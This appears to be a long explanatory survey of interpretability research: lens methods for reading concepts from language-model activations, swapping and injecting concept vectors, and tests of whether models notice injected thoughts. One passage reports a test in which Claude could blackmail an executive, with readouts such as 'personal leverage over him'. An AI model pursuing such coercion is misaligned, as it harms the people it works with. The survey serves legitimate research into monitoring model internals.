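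Claude's readouts have the same gaps. In a test where the model could blackmail an executive, the J-lens showed "black" and "ext", presumably the start of "extortion". On a question about photosynthesis, the closest token it showed was "phot". Over 126 multi-hop prompts, it detected intermediate concepts with one-token names well, but did much worse as the names got longer.

Summing or averaging the tokens' vectors gives "black hole" the same vector as "hole black". Averaging the scores of a word's tokens instead didn't help on Claude. A J-lens vector for the whole phrase is hard to compute because the model only assigns a probability to "hole" once "black" is in the text.

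Three earlier methods deal with whole phrases:

- **Patchscopes** (Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2024) inserts an activation into a new prompt and has the model describe it in words. This takes little preparation, but the description may be plausible and wrong. *Faithful-Patchscopes* (2026) found that familiar word associations can override what the activation contains. The method also produces only text, so it supplies no vector for a swap.
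- **Template Lens** computes a vector for each entry in a fixed list, which for Claude had about 12,700 common words. Its main weakness is that it can never find a concept outside the list.
- **Oracle Lens** trains one model to propose short phrases for an activation and another to turn phrases into vectors. It rewards the first for phrases whose vectors add up to something close to the activation. It needs no list, but training is expensive.

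To build a Template Lens vector for a word w, Claude writes short passages that lead up to the word and stop just before it. The subject model reads them, and the researchers average its activations at the last token. The vector is then

t(w) = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ · (μ(w) − μ)

μ(w) is the average for the word, and μ is the average for all words. Σ is the covariance of the activations, and λ is a small number that keeps the inverse stable. The inverse reduces the weight of directions in which activations generally vary a lot, leaving those that distinguish this word from others.

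Template vectors worked on Claude where vectors for first tokens did not. Asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* and *The Nutcracker*, Claude answers "Russian". Swapping the template vector for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven changed the answer to "German", and the reverse swap worked on a question about Beethoven. Swapping the J-lens vectors for the names' first tokens, "tch" and "beeth", changed neither answer.

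The Template Lens learns from passages in which the model is about to say the word. Like the tuned lens, it sometimes skips the intermediate step and shows the answer too early. A few words ranked highly in many transcripts where they had no apparent relevance, so the researchers deleted them from the list.

The Oracle Lens gave richer readouts than the J-lens. At the sign-off of an email in the blackmail test, the J-lens produced only "black", while the Oracle Lens produced "expose his affair and" and "personal leverage over him". At most positions, however, the Oracle Lens's phrases look like continuations of the text, and comments on the situation appear mainly at full stops, line breaks and similar tokens. Together, the phrases accounted for 31 percent of the variation in Claude Haiku 4.5's activations, after these were rescaled to have equal variance in all directions.

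### How Concept Lens builds a vector for a phrase

In *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, Xijie Gong, Zimeng Huang and Tonghan Wang present Concept Lens, a method meant to produce vectors for whole phrases without a fixed list or newly trained models. The model completes the fragments that a lens finds, and the method then checks each completed phrase against the activation.

To propose candidate concepts, the method first takes up to 60 tokens at each layer from the top 100 of an ordinary lens readout. It puts each token into a prompt containing the original question and a statement that a model reading it will think of a concept beginning with that token. The same model then completes the phrase, to at most four tokens. From "black" it might produce "black hole", "black hole boundary" and "black body". The method keeps up to 25 candidates per layer.

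The second step derives a vector for each candidate from a new text, the carrier prompt. It tells the model to remember a concept, names the candidate and continues with "Fact: The capital of France is Paris." The method reads the activations in that last sentence. The sentence is the same for every candidate, and attention lets the earlier phrase influence it, so differences between the activations must come from the candidate. The vector is a weighted average of them:

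v(C) = Σ α(t) · (h(t) − μ(t))

In this formula, h(t) is the activation at position t, and μ(t) is its average over 300 other concepts. Subtracting μ(t) removes what the sentence about Paris contributes by itself. The weights α(t) are larger at positions where the method works best on one-token words, whose J-lens vectors are already known.

The method reads the carrier prompt at only one layer, for example layer 27 in Llama-3.1-8B. To compare the candidate with an activation from layer 20, it searches for a layer-20 vector that would have nearly the same average effect on the last layer, with a penalty for very long vectors.

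The third step scores the candidate:

score(C) = m · ⟨unit(norm(J · v(C))), norm(J · h)⟩

J is the lens matrix for the layer, h is the activation and m is a constant. "Unit" scales a vector to length one, so only its direction counts. Single tokens are scored in the same way from their rows in W_U, so phrases and tokens can be ranked together. Suppose norm(J · h) is (3, 4) and m is 1. Then "black hole", with direction (0.6, 0.8), scores 5.0; the token "black", with direction (0.8, 0.6), scores 4.8; and "black coffee", with direction (1, 0), scores 3.0. The score does not depend on how likely the model was to write the phrase in the first step.

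The researchers checked the derived vectors on 500 words that each have their own token. They forced the model to read each word in two pieces, such as "air" and "port", and derived a vector from the carrier prompt. In at least 98 percent of cases, the J-lens vector closest to the derived one, out of all 500, belonged to the right word. Averaging the vectors of the two pieces identified the right word in at most 67 percent of cases. The derived vectors are good enough to identify a word but are not copies of its J-lens vector. In a similar check with the R-lens, the variant that reads earlier layers better, the median cosine between derived and original directions was only 0.34 to 0.45.

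Another check addresses concepts that share a first token, as black holes and black coffee do. It used 37 such pairs, with one question for each concept. A pair counted as solved if the activation from each question gave a higher score to that question's concept than to the other. Each of the five models solved between 19 and 26 pairs. Guessing would solve about nine. Using the vector for the shared first token would solve none, because it gives both concepts the same score. The method therefore picks up information beyond the first token, but it failed on at least 11 pairs in every model.

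### The benchmark, and where the concepts go missing

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote the main test's 2,400 questions, in 1,200 pairs. Each question described its intermediate concept without naming it, and every concept's name was two to four tokens long. The two questions in a pair were about the same property of different concepts, so they could also be used for swaps. A concept counted as found if it ranked in the top ten at any layer of the model's workspace band. Averaged over five models, Concept Lens found 36.6 percent of the concepts when built on the J-lens and 54.5 percent when built on the R-lens. The Template Lens found 21.7 percent.

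| Model | J-lens version | R-lens version | Template Lens | R-lens version, concept supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.3% | 61.9% | 19.9% | 95.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 37.4% | 52.6% | 22.2% | 90.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 31.5% | 55.7% | 21.0% | 90.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23.1% | 40.3% | 21.9% | 90.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 46.5% | 61.8% | 23.5% | 81.8% |

The last column shows the results when the researchers added the right concept to the candidates. The score then nearly always ranked it in the top ten, so most failures occur because the right phrase never becomes a candidate. On average, the J-lens version proposed the right phrase in 44 percent of cases and the R-lens version in 62 percent. Given the question and the correct first token, the models produced the rest of the name exactly in 90 percent of cases. Most missing candidates are therefore probably due to the first token being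 absent from the lens readout or the search dropping the phrase.

The Template Lens did worse for a similar reason. Its list covered only 25.7 percent of the concepts, even with 38,400 entries, three times the usual size. It found about 84 percent of the concepts it covered, the same share that the J-lens version found of the concepts it had proposed. When the researchers supplied every missing concept, the Template Lens found 68 to 81 percent, less than Concept Lens. That comparison isn't quite even, because each concept competed with all 38,400 entries in the Template Lens but with at most 25 other phrases per layer in Concept Lens.

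Counting a success at any layer is generous, since the workspace bands contain 26 to 52 layers. Chance still can't explain the results, because a randomly shuffled ranking would have found the concept in fewer than one case in a thousand.

The wording of the question matters a lot for some models. On about 1,500 of the questions, the researchers changed the form and added "Please provide only the answer:". With the J-lens version, 31 to 56 percent of the concepts still ranked in the top ten for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B, but only 0.3 to 4.2 percent did for Qwen3-14B, depending on the form. Qwen3-14B may not compute the intermediate for questions in those forms, or it may represent it in a way the lens can't read.

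Concept Lens takes little preparation if a lens already exists. For Qwen3.6-27B, it needed at most 0.1 hours on an A100, a data-centre graphics card, and reading 52 layers took about four seconds. Gong and colleagues estimate that an Oracle Lens takes 2,000 to 4,000 A100 hours for one layer. They compared the two at layer 44 of Qwen3.6-27B, the only layer the public Oracle Lens can read. All the methods mentioned the right concept in fewer than 3 percent of cases, so the test is weak evidence about which is better. Few first tokens were readable at that depth, and most appeared around layers 50 to 60.

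### Could the question supply the concept?

In the first step of Concept Lens, the model proposing candidates has access to the question. If the question describes an object whose gravity traps light, the model can propose "black hole" without using an activation. "Black hole" could then appear in the readout because the proposer inferred it from the question, even if the activation didn't contain that concept.

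Gong and colleagues measured how often this could happen by giving the proposer the question but no token from the lens. They also compared ranking the resulting candidates by how well they matched the activation with ranking them by how likely the model was to write the phrase. The last two columns cover only cases where the right concept was among the candidates.

| Model | Proposed with R-lens token | Proposed from question alone | Top ten by activation | Top ten by likelihood |
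|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.6% | 43.0% | 98.3% | 70.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 60.8% | 43.7% | 86.6% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 65.6% | 51.3% | 85.1% | 82.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 43.0% | 61.7% | 88.2% | 84.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.5% | 70.6% | 90.0% | 88.1% |

The proposals included the concept in about 54 percent of cases on average when based on the question alone, and in 62 percent when a token from the lens was added. On Qwen3.6-27B, adding the lens token made the proposals worse. A phrase's presence among the candidates is therefore no evidence that the activation contains it, and such evidence has to come entirely from the score.

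The score is computed only from the phrase and the activation. To check that it depends on the activation, the researchers took pairs of questions, pooled the candidates for both, and swapped the two activations while keeping the vectors fixed. The right concept ranked in the top ten of the pool in 61 to 88 percent of cases with the correct activation, but in only 1 to 11 percent with the other question's activation. A proposer's guess therefore doesn't get a high score with just any activation.

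This rules out the simplest version of the worry, but the score could still reflect the general topic rather than the specific concept. The activation comes from the same question, so it contains whatever information the model has extracted from the description. An activation that represented only gravity, light and astronomy might also match "black hole" better than it does the concept from an unrelated question. The score did poorly at the harder task of distinguishing closely related concepts. With the correct activation, the right concept ranked first in only 5 to 13 percent of cases, although the pool held at most 50 phrases. Some of the competing phrases may have been other names for the same thing. Even so, the score at a single layer seems better at identifying the general topic than the exact concept.

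The last two columns of the table are similar for the larger models. In Llama-3.1-8B, the activation was a much better guide than the likelihood of the phrase. In the three largest models it was better by only 2 to 4 percentage points, and it had the advantage of taking the best result from dozens of layers, while the likelihood gave a single ranking. A high rank for "black hole" in Llama-3.3-70B therefore adds little to what one could learn by asking the model to guess the concept from the question.

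Comparisons with a fixed phrase are more informative. In one example, Llama-3.1-8B read the same remark in a sarcastic and a sincere context. The phrase "humour or irony" ranked third in the sarcastic context and 4,930th in the sincere one. In another example, the model read two sets of statements about people's ages, one of which was contradictory, and answered "Noor is the youngest" to both. The readout for the contradictory set favoured "contradiction between the statements", although the answer didn't mention a contradiction. Both are selected examples without a success rate.

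### What swapping the phrases does

A swap tests the derived vectors without relying on the proposer, because the experimenter chooses both concepts. For each question, Gong and colleagues removed the vector for its concept from the activations at the last 12 positions and added the vector for the paired question's concept at the last few positions. They set the added vector's strength to the amount of that concept measured in the paired question, rather than tuning it to get the desired answer.

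The paired question's answer entered the model's top ten in 28 to 61 percent of trials, depending on the model and the lens. A stricter measure also required the original answer to drop out of the top ten, and the swap met it in 59 percent of trials on Llama-3.3-70B, 38 to 44 percent on the three smallest models, and 16 to 19 percent on Qwen3.6-27B. Neither measure requires the new answer to rank first, so the model might still have written something else.

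Removing the old concept and adding the new one both contributed. Adding the new concept alone brought in the new answer but often left the old one in the top ten. Removing the old concept alone brought in the new answer in only about 4 to 5 percent of trials. Adding random vectors of the same strength gave a clean exchange in at most 1.6 percent of trials, compared with 7 to 55 percent for adding the right vector. The derived vectors therefore worked better than random ones even on Qwen3.6-27B, where the effect was weakest.

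Template vectors gave a clean exchange in only 1 to 10 percent of these trials, which is surprising after the Tchaikovsky result. On Claude, Gurnee and colleagues found that template swaps worked about equally well for names of any length. Gong and colleagues used different models and applied the swap only at the last positions in a fixed set of layers, whereas the Claude experiments applied it throughout the workspace band. A vector that distinguishes a word well from others may also work poorly when added, because its formula gives less weight to the directions in which activations vary most.

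### Tokens that name an operation

The readouts of Qwen3.6-27B include the Chinese tokens for "what does it mean" and "this sentence". These seem to name an operation rather than what a question is about, such as black holes or Tchaikovsky. Researchers working on the model call such tokens meta-tokens.

To test whether these meta-tokens matter, the researchers steered the model away from them by subtracting a multiple of their J-lens vectors from the activations. One prompt was "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat." Qwen normally explains the pun on "beat", but the steered model praised eggs as highly nutritious and listed their benefits. It also stopped rhyming when it continued a poem, and answered a request for wordplay with plain facts about cats. Subtracting random vectors had little or no effect.

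This suggests that the directions are involved in interpreting ambiguous text. But reducing their amount in the activation to zero generally changed nothing. The researchers suspect that the J-lens vector only approximates the true direction, so some of the concept survives its removal. Subtracting more than was there also puts the activation in an unusual state, which makes the result harder to interpret.

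In a second case, Qwen showed the token "gcd", for greatest common divisor, on every test question that asked for the least common multiple of two numbers. One standard method for finding the least common multiple is to multiply the two numbers and divide by their greatest common divisor. For 27 and 90, that gives 2,430 / 9 = 270.

The J-lens vector for "gcd" had no effect on the answer, so the researchers built a vector for each value of the divisor by averaging activations over questions with that divisor. When they replaced the vector for 9 with the vector for 3, some of Qwen's answers changed from 270 (2,430 / 9) to 810 (2,430 / 3). The "gcd" token had therefore correctly indicated a method Qwen uses, though Qwen may use other methods as well.

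A third meta-token is Chinese for "most likely". It often appeared on open questions, such as where John went when he ran out of pencils. Qwen usually listed several possibilities and gave a single answer in fewer than 12 percent of its attempts. With the token pushed down, it gave a single answer far more often, such as "He went to the stationery store."

Most of these tokens are Chinese, probably because Qwen has single tokens for some Chinese phrases but not for their English equivalents. The researchers also searched automatically for more meta-tokens in ordinary prose, questions, mathematics and conversations with coding agents. Most of the frequent candidates were predictable from the surrounding text, and only a handful qualified as meta-tokens. They suspect that Qwen represents many more such operations but has no single token for them.

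## How a concept is injected, removed or exchanged

Experimenters change activations in four basic ways. They can add a concept vector, project one out, swap the amounts of two concept vectors in the activation, or replace the whole activation with one from another prompt. These operations keep different amounts of the original activation, so they differ in how much experimenters can learn about one concept from a changed answer.

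### Four operations on one activation

In this example, the activation is h = (3, 0.8, 5), and the concept vectors, each of length one, are v_s = (1, 0, 0) for soccer and v_t = (0.6, 0.8, 0) for rugby. The third number of h stands for everything unrelated to sport. The readout scores are the inner products of h with the two vectors, which are 3 for soccer and 2.44 for rugby.

| Operation | New activation | Soccer score | Rugby score |
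|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 0.8, 5) | 3 | 2.44 |
| Add 2 · v_t | (4.2, 2.4, 5) | 4.2 | 4.44 |
| Project out v_s | (0, 0.8, 5) | 0 | 0.64 |
| Swap v_s and v_t | (2.44, 1.92, 5) | 2.44 | 3 |
| Replace with another activation | (1, 3, 2) | 1 | 3 |

Adding a vector, also called steering, follows the formula

h′ = h + αv

The strength α sets how much of the concept is added. Injection removes nothing, so soccer is still present after the experimenter adds rugby. Its score rises from 3 to 4.2 because the two vectors overlap. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, derive the general rule for J-lens vectors. To first order, adding one word's vector changes every other word's score in proportion to the inner product of the two words' vectors. An experimenter can therefore predict the side effects of a small injection from the vectors alone.

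Projecting a vector out removes the concept. For a vector v of length one,

h′ = h − ⟨h, v⟩v

Removing a concept doesn't require choosing a strength, because the formula subtracts exactly the amount that the readout measures. Everything perpendicular to v stays the same. The rugby direction isn't perpendicular to the soccer direction, so removing soccer also lowers the rugby score from 2.44 to 0.64.

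For a coordinate swap, the experimenter first works out how much of each vector the activation contains. These amounts, a and b, must satisfy a · v_s + b · v_t = (3, 0.8, 0). The second number gives 0.8b = 0.8, so b = 1, and the first gives a + 0.6 = 3, so a = 2.4. The amounts differ from the readout scores because the overlap between the vectors counts towards both scores. Exchanging a and b gives 1 · v_s + 2.4 · v_t = (2.44, 1.92, 0), and adding back the unchanged third number gives (2.44, 1.92, 5). The two scores are exchanged exactly, as they are whenever the vectors have equal length.

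*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* writes the swap for activations of any size as

c = V†h, h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

V is the matrix with v_s and v_t as its columns. Multiplying h by its pseudoinverse V† gives the two amounts c, and σ swaps them. In Qwen3.6-27B, this would change the activation within a two-dimensional plane and leave the other 5,118 dimensions unchanged. The size of the change depends on the activation, and the swap would do nothing if h contained equal amounts of soccer and rugby. Experimenters can also multiply the change by a factor to make it stronger.

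Activation patching, used in the translation experiments on Llama-2-7B, replaces the whole activation h at a given layer and position, so it requires no concept vector. Activations at other positions keep their values, and later layers can still draw on them. A changed answer doesn't show which part of the copied activation was responsible, but researchers can narrow this down by patching something smaller. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, replaced only the outputs of selected attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention block. The croissant injection into Llama-2-7B mixed two prompts' attention outputs instead of replacing one with the other.

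### Where the vectors come from

The usual way to make a concept vector is to compare prompts. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic describes a simple version in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). Claude received the prompt "Tell me about {word}." for many different words, and Lindsey recorded the activation at the token just before the reply. The vector for a word is its activation minus the average over other words:

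v(word) = h(word) − average of h(other words)

The subtraction removes what all these prompts have in common, for example that a user has asked for an explanation and that a reply is about to begin.

There are many ways to compute the direction that represents a concept. For abstract concepts such as betrayal, *Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) averages activations over 20 sentences that express the concept and subtracts the average over 20 that express a contrasting one. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) collects activations for many pairs of prompts, "Please talk about" a concept and "Please talk about anything", and takes the direction along which the activations vary most.

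A vector made this way also contains whatever tends to accompany the concept in the chosen prompts, so a vector for bread may include baking, food and the intention to explain something. A fitted J-lens already supplies a vector for every token, so there is no need to write prompts about bread.

The two kinds of vector differ substantially. Gurnee and colleagues took concept vectors from Claude Sonnet 4.5, made with the "Tell me about" prompt, and approximated each as a sum of 16 J-lens vectors. The sum accounted for a median of 6 to 7 percent of the concept vector's variance, which corresponds to a cosine of about 0.25 between the sum and the concept vector.

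Nanda points out in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* that errors in a vector also matter more for interventions than for readouts. Suppose the model's true direction for a concept is (0.8, 0.6), the activation is (4, 3), and the lens gives the direction (1, 0), whose cosine with the true one is 0.8. The readout would find the concept easily. But projecting out the lens direction leaves (0, 3), which retains 36 percent of the concept. The experimenter could subtract more of the lens direction, as in the meta-token experiments, but the concept is gone only when the activation reaches (−2.25, 3).

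### Strength, layer and position

A vector of length 10 is a large change in a layer where activations have length 20, and a negligible one where they have length 500. Many researchers therefore set the strength relative to the typical length r of an activation at that layer, using a concept vector v of length one:

h′ = h + α · r · v

Papers define injection strength differently, so their numbers are not comparable. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, define r as the median activation length over the tokens of a sample prompt, so a strength of 4 means that the injected vector is four times as long as a typical activation. For Hahami and colleagues, a strength of 4 means a vector of length 4. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, multiply the raw difference between two activations by 4. Under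 every definition, too strong an injection makes the output incoherent.

A concept vector has to be injected early enough for later layers to use it, but late enough that it represents the concept at that layer. A common solution is to inject the vector at the layer it was extracted from. If one layer then works better than another, the difference could come from the vector or from the processing in later layers.

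Injecting at every position is the simplest option, because the experimenter doesn't have to know where the model represents the concept. A narrower injection can show where the concept has its effect. Murphy and Brostow gave Qwen3-VL-2B, a model that answers questions about images, a photo of a dog. They added the difference between the vectors for "elephant" and "dog" to the activations for the image, and the model's answer changed from "dog" to "elephant". The effect was limited to the region of the image where they added the vector. They took the vectors from Llama-3.1-8B, a text-only model, and converted them to Qwen's coordinates with a single rotation fitted on other words.

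### When the injected concept is the answer

In the simplest experiments, the model only has to name the concept. Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it in one word. At the colon before the answer, the J-lens readout showed "Soccer" strongly, and Claude answered "Soccer". When they swapped the J-lens vectors for "Soccer" and "Rugby" at all token positions, Claude answered "Rugby".

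They repeated this with 14 categories, including languages and animals. Each time, they swapped in a random item from the same category that wasn't already among Claude's ten most likely answers. The new item reached the top five answers in 88 percent of trials.

This test is easy for a J-lens vector, because the vector is defined as the direction that most increases the model's tendency to output a given word. The result confirms that the vectors work at full strength, not only for the tiny changes used to compute them. It doesn't show that Claude would use "Rugby" in further reasoning, for example to answer how many players are on a team, but two-hop swaps do test this.

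The researchers then asked whether other representations of the same concept would work equally well. They split each "Tell me about" vector into the part made of J-lens vectors and the remainder, and ran the swaps with each part separately:

| Vectors used in the swap | New item in the top five |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% |
| J-lens part of the concept vectors | 59% |
| Remainder of the concept vectors | 5% |

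The remainder accounts for about 93 percent of a concept vector's variance but had almost no effect on the answer. However, the researchers rescaled both parts to the same length, which made the J-lens part about four times longer and barely changed the remainder. The comparison therefore shows which direction has more effect at equal length, not which part contributes more at its natural size. In a related experiment, the remainder rarely led Claude to name the concept even at several times the strength, which reduces this concern.

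The remaining 5 percent also seems to depend on the J-lens directions. Later layers could have detected the concept in the remainder and written it back along its J-lens vector. When the researchers prevented this by holding the amounts of the relevant J-lens vectors at their original values at every layer and position, the remainder's effect on the swaps fell to zero.

### Does the model notice?

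A model that answers "Rugby" after a swap gives no sign of the swap. Lindsey tested whether models can detect an injection by telling several Claude models that researchers might inject "thoughts" into their activations, then asking whether they detected one and what it was about. After Lindsey injected a vector made from text in capital letters, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought and related it to loudness or shouting. It reported the thought before writing anything about loudness, so it couldn't have inferred the injection from its own text.

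At the best layer, about two thirds of the way through the model, and the best strength, Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the concept in about 20 percent of trials. In 100 control trials without an injection, none of the production models claimed to detect one. Other results help to rule out simple explanations:

- The same injections didn't make Claude answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions whose answer was "no".
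- Claude might have claimed a detection only to get a chance to mention the concept. Lindsey therefore allowed it to talk about any concept if it detected nothing. The detection rate was still 18 percent.
- Random vectors worked much less well. Even when they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, Claude noticed only 9 of 100, whereas concept vectors worked best at strengths 2 and 4.

The question made a large difference. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injection raised the share of affirmative answers from 20 to 42 percent, but Claude appeared to recognise the injected concept in just 2 of 50 answers.

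On smaller open models, the yes-or-no question can be badly misleading. Hahami and colleagues injected vectors into Llama-3.1-8B and compared the scores of "YES" and "NO". Without an injection, "NO" led by 3.96. A strong injection at the first layer raised "YES" by 3.19 relative to "NO", which on average was too little to change the model's answer but counted as 97.3 percent accuracy after correction for its initial preference. The same injection raised "YES" by 3.22 on absurd questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Over 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.999, so the injection was pushing the model towards "YES" regardless of the question.

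This push can't help a model identify where an injection took place. When Hahami and colleagues injected a vector into one of ten sentences, Llama-3.1-8B identified the right sentence up to 88 percent of the time. It also identified which of two sentences had received the stronger injection with up to 83 percent accuracy. Both abilities were limited to injections in early layers, disappearing by about layer 10.

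However, a model may not need much insight into its own state to locate an injection. Rubin and colleagues ran a nine-sentence version of the test on the base model of OLMo 3 32B, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions. The model chose the right sentence in 89.6 percent of trials when they injected at layer 0, but in only 37.7 percent at layer 6. A linear probe on the activation at the end of the prompt reached 99.1 percent for the layer-0 injections. Before the network had received any training, a probe reached 37.2 percent, compared with 11.1 percent for guessing. An injection therefore leaves a trace that spreads through random weights, and training may only have to teach the model to report it.

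Zou and colleagues made the task harder by adding "none" as a possible answer and changing just one of ten candidate tokens. Averaged over different sets of labels, the models named the right position in 44 to 66 percent of trials:

| Model | Right position after an injection | "None" without an injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66% | 88% |

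These figures are for concepts that had worked well in a preliminary test. A group of 32 attention heads in the middle layers influenced whether the model reported any position, and one or two heads in a later layer helped select the position. When the researchers redirected the later heads' attention to another candidate, the models most often reported that candidate instead.

The two location studies seem to disagree about random vectors. In Zou and colleagues' test, the models located them less often than chance. In Rubin and colleagues' test, OLMo located at least 79 percent of them, since half the trials used random vectors and overall accuracy was 89.6 percent. One possible reason is that OLMo had to choose a sentence, whereas the models in Zou and colleagues' test could answer "none". Rubin and colleagues also injected into every token of a sentence at layer 0, which is a much larger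 disturbance.

In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) asked eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters whether their computation had been altered. The models did no better than chance, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.5007. Yet linear probes detected the changes in the activations of two of these models with 75 and 95.8 percent accuracy, so the information was present in those two models but didn't reach their answers.

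### Apple, whatever the concept

Lederman and Mahowald argue that models detect that something is unusual but not what it is, an effect they call content-agnostic. They tested 821 concepts on two open models well above the mid-size range, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Counting only coherent answers, Qwen reported an injection in up to 53.9 percent of trials and Llama in up to 31.7 percent, depending on the layer. Qwen named the right concept in at most 13.9 percent of trials and Llama in at most 12.9 percent. Neither model reported an injection in the control trials.

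The models' wrong guesses were mostly common, concrete and pleasant things. Of the 4,733 wrong concepts that Qwen named, 3,542 were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3 percent. If the models had partial access to the injected concept, one would expect their wrong guesses to be related to it, such as "rain" for "snow".

Lederman and Mahowald explain the correct guesses as ordinary steering. A model with an injected snow vector becomes more likely to write "snow", whether or not it has recognised the concept. Three further results fit this explanation:

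- When they put the injected word into the model's earlier reply, naming improved more than detection. At one layer, Qwen's rate of correct naming rose from 6.1 to 23.8 percent.
- When they stopped the injection before Qwen's reply began, it detected injections about as often as before. For injections in the middle and later layers, however, it mentioned the concept much less.
- Qwen's wrong guesses came about 12 words into the reply. Correct guesses came after about 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer, as if the steering needed time to overcome "apple".

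Qwen's reports of injected thoughts are weaker evidence of detection than its lack of false alarms suggests. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself. Even at one of the better layers, an injection made Qwen report feeling that it had hands in 29 percent of trials. It reported an injected thought more often when asked about one, so some of the effect may be specific to that question, but much of it is a general readiness to agree with strange suggestions.

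*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes a possible mechanism for how the 62-layer Gemma3-27B detects an injection. In this account, different injected vectors activate different features soon after the injection, and these features suppress a common set of later ones that normally produce the answer "No". Naming the concept depends on largely separate mechanisms in later layers. Because different concepts suppress the same "No" features, the model can detect an injection without being able to name the concept.

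The study also found that training can hide a model's ability to detect an injection. After the researchers removed the direction associated with refusing requests, Gemma's detection rate rose from 10.8 to 63.8 percent, while false alarms rose from 0 to 7.3 percent. Gemma's base model claimed to detect an injection about 40 percent of the time whether or not there was one.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found stronger evidence that some information about the concept survives after the injection stops. They injected vectors into layers 21 to 42 of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B during the first turn of a conversation and stopped before asking about them, so any effect on the answer had to come from what the attention blocks had stored for the earlier tokens. When the prompt only asked whether there had been an injection, the model gave "yes" a probability of 0.3 percent after an injection and 0.2 percent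 without one. When the prompt also included a document explaining how a model could access its earlier states, the probabilities were 39.9 and 0.8 percent.

*Latent Introspection (and other open-source introspection papers)*, by vgel, Vaněk and colleagues, reports that Qwen was poor at naming the injected concept unaided but could often pick it from a list of nine. With the most favourable prompt, a logit-lens readout near the end of the model identified "programming" in 99.9 percent of cases and "death" in 89 percent, but never "cats" or "bread". These results rule out a purely generic disturbance, but they don't refute Lederman and Mahowald's objection that leftover steering could raise the probability of the right item on a list without the model recognising the concept as injected.

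The effect of the explanatory document also varies between models. It helped Qwen2.5-Coder-32B but lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.3-70B from 75.2 to 37.9 percent. With a vaguer question, the Qwen model did best when the prompt contained meaningless filler text. A low detection rate with one prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model can't detect injections.

Gurnee and colleagues also found that a concept can remain available to Claude Sonnet 4.5 after the injection has ended. They began Claude's reply with the claim that it had detected an injected thought. Without an injection, the concept most likely to come next was "elephant". When they had injected the J-lens vector for "lightning" during the user's message, Claude named lightning instead, and it named the injected concept in most trials with other vectors too. It didn't write "lightning" earlier in the reply, so the injection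 affected the answer only at the point where Claude would name a concept. Because the researchers supplied the claim of detection, the experiment tests only whether Claude can name the injected concept.

A model may correctly detect an injection without being able to distinguish its internal state from its input. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added a condition in which the prompt alone pushed the model towards a concept. Four open models often wrongly reported an injection in this condition, even when told to distinguish the two. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models react to anything unusual.

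Training can make models much more reliable at detecting and naming injected concepts. *Steering Awareness* (2025) trained models to report injected vectors, and according to vgel and colleagues' summary, the best one detected 95.5 percent of injections with new concepts and named 71.2 percent of the concepts. In Gemma 2 9B, the vectors for different concepts started out in different directions but rotated towards a shared "detection direction" in later layers. Although the trained models could notice injections, they were easier to steer than before training.

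## Does the answer follow when the intermediate is changed?

Finding "Japan" in the middle layers doesn't establish that a model gets from sushi to Tokyo by way of Japan. The usual argument for that conclusion has three premises:

1. "Japan" is readable in the middle layers, although neither the prompt nor the answer contains it.
2. When an experimenter exchanges Japan for France in those layers, the model answers "Paris".
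3. The exchange didn't itself bring in "Paris". The later layers derived the new answer from the new country.

If all three premises are true, the model computes its answer through the country, at least on that prompt. They don't settle whether it could also reach Tokyo without the country. Readouts establish the first premise, and counting successful exchanges tests the second. The third is harder to test, because a vector for France might also encode some information about Paris.

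### Evidence before 2026

Researchers used two-hop questions to test lens readouts well before the J-lens existed. Zahedi and colleagues recount that Yang and colleagues and Biran and colleagues, in separate 2024 papers, used such readouts to argue that models resolve multi-hop questions internally.

According to *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), Biran and colleagues also copied activations from later layers back into earlier ones, and models then did better on multi-hop questions. The title of the 2024 paper, *Hopping Too Late*, suggests why. If a model works out the country in a late layer, few layers remain for looking up the capital, and moving the result to an earlier layer leaves more. But the experiment moved whole activations, so it doesn't show that the information about the country caused the improvement.

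Li and colleagues came closer to the argument above. They used the logit lens to find the intermediate concept in the middle layers, then changed activations along the directions they had decoded. This redirected the answer.

In the best-known case, from 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". They built an attribution graph, a diagram of how internal features influence one another and the output, and found that the model used an internal representation of Texas to reach "Austin". When they replaced it with one of California, the model answered "Sacramento". The 2026 experiments tested how often such substitutions succeed.

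### Fifty two-hop questions on Claude

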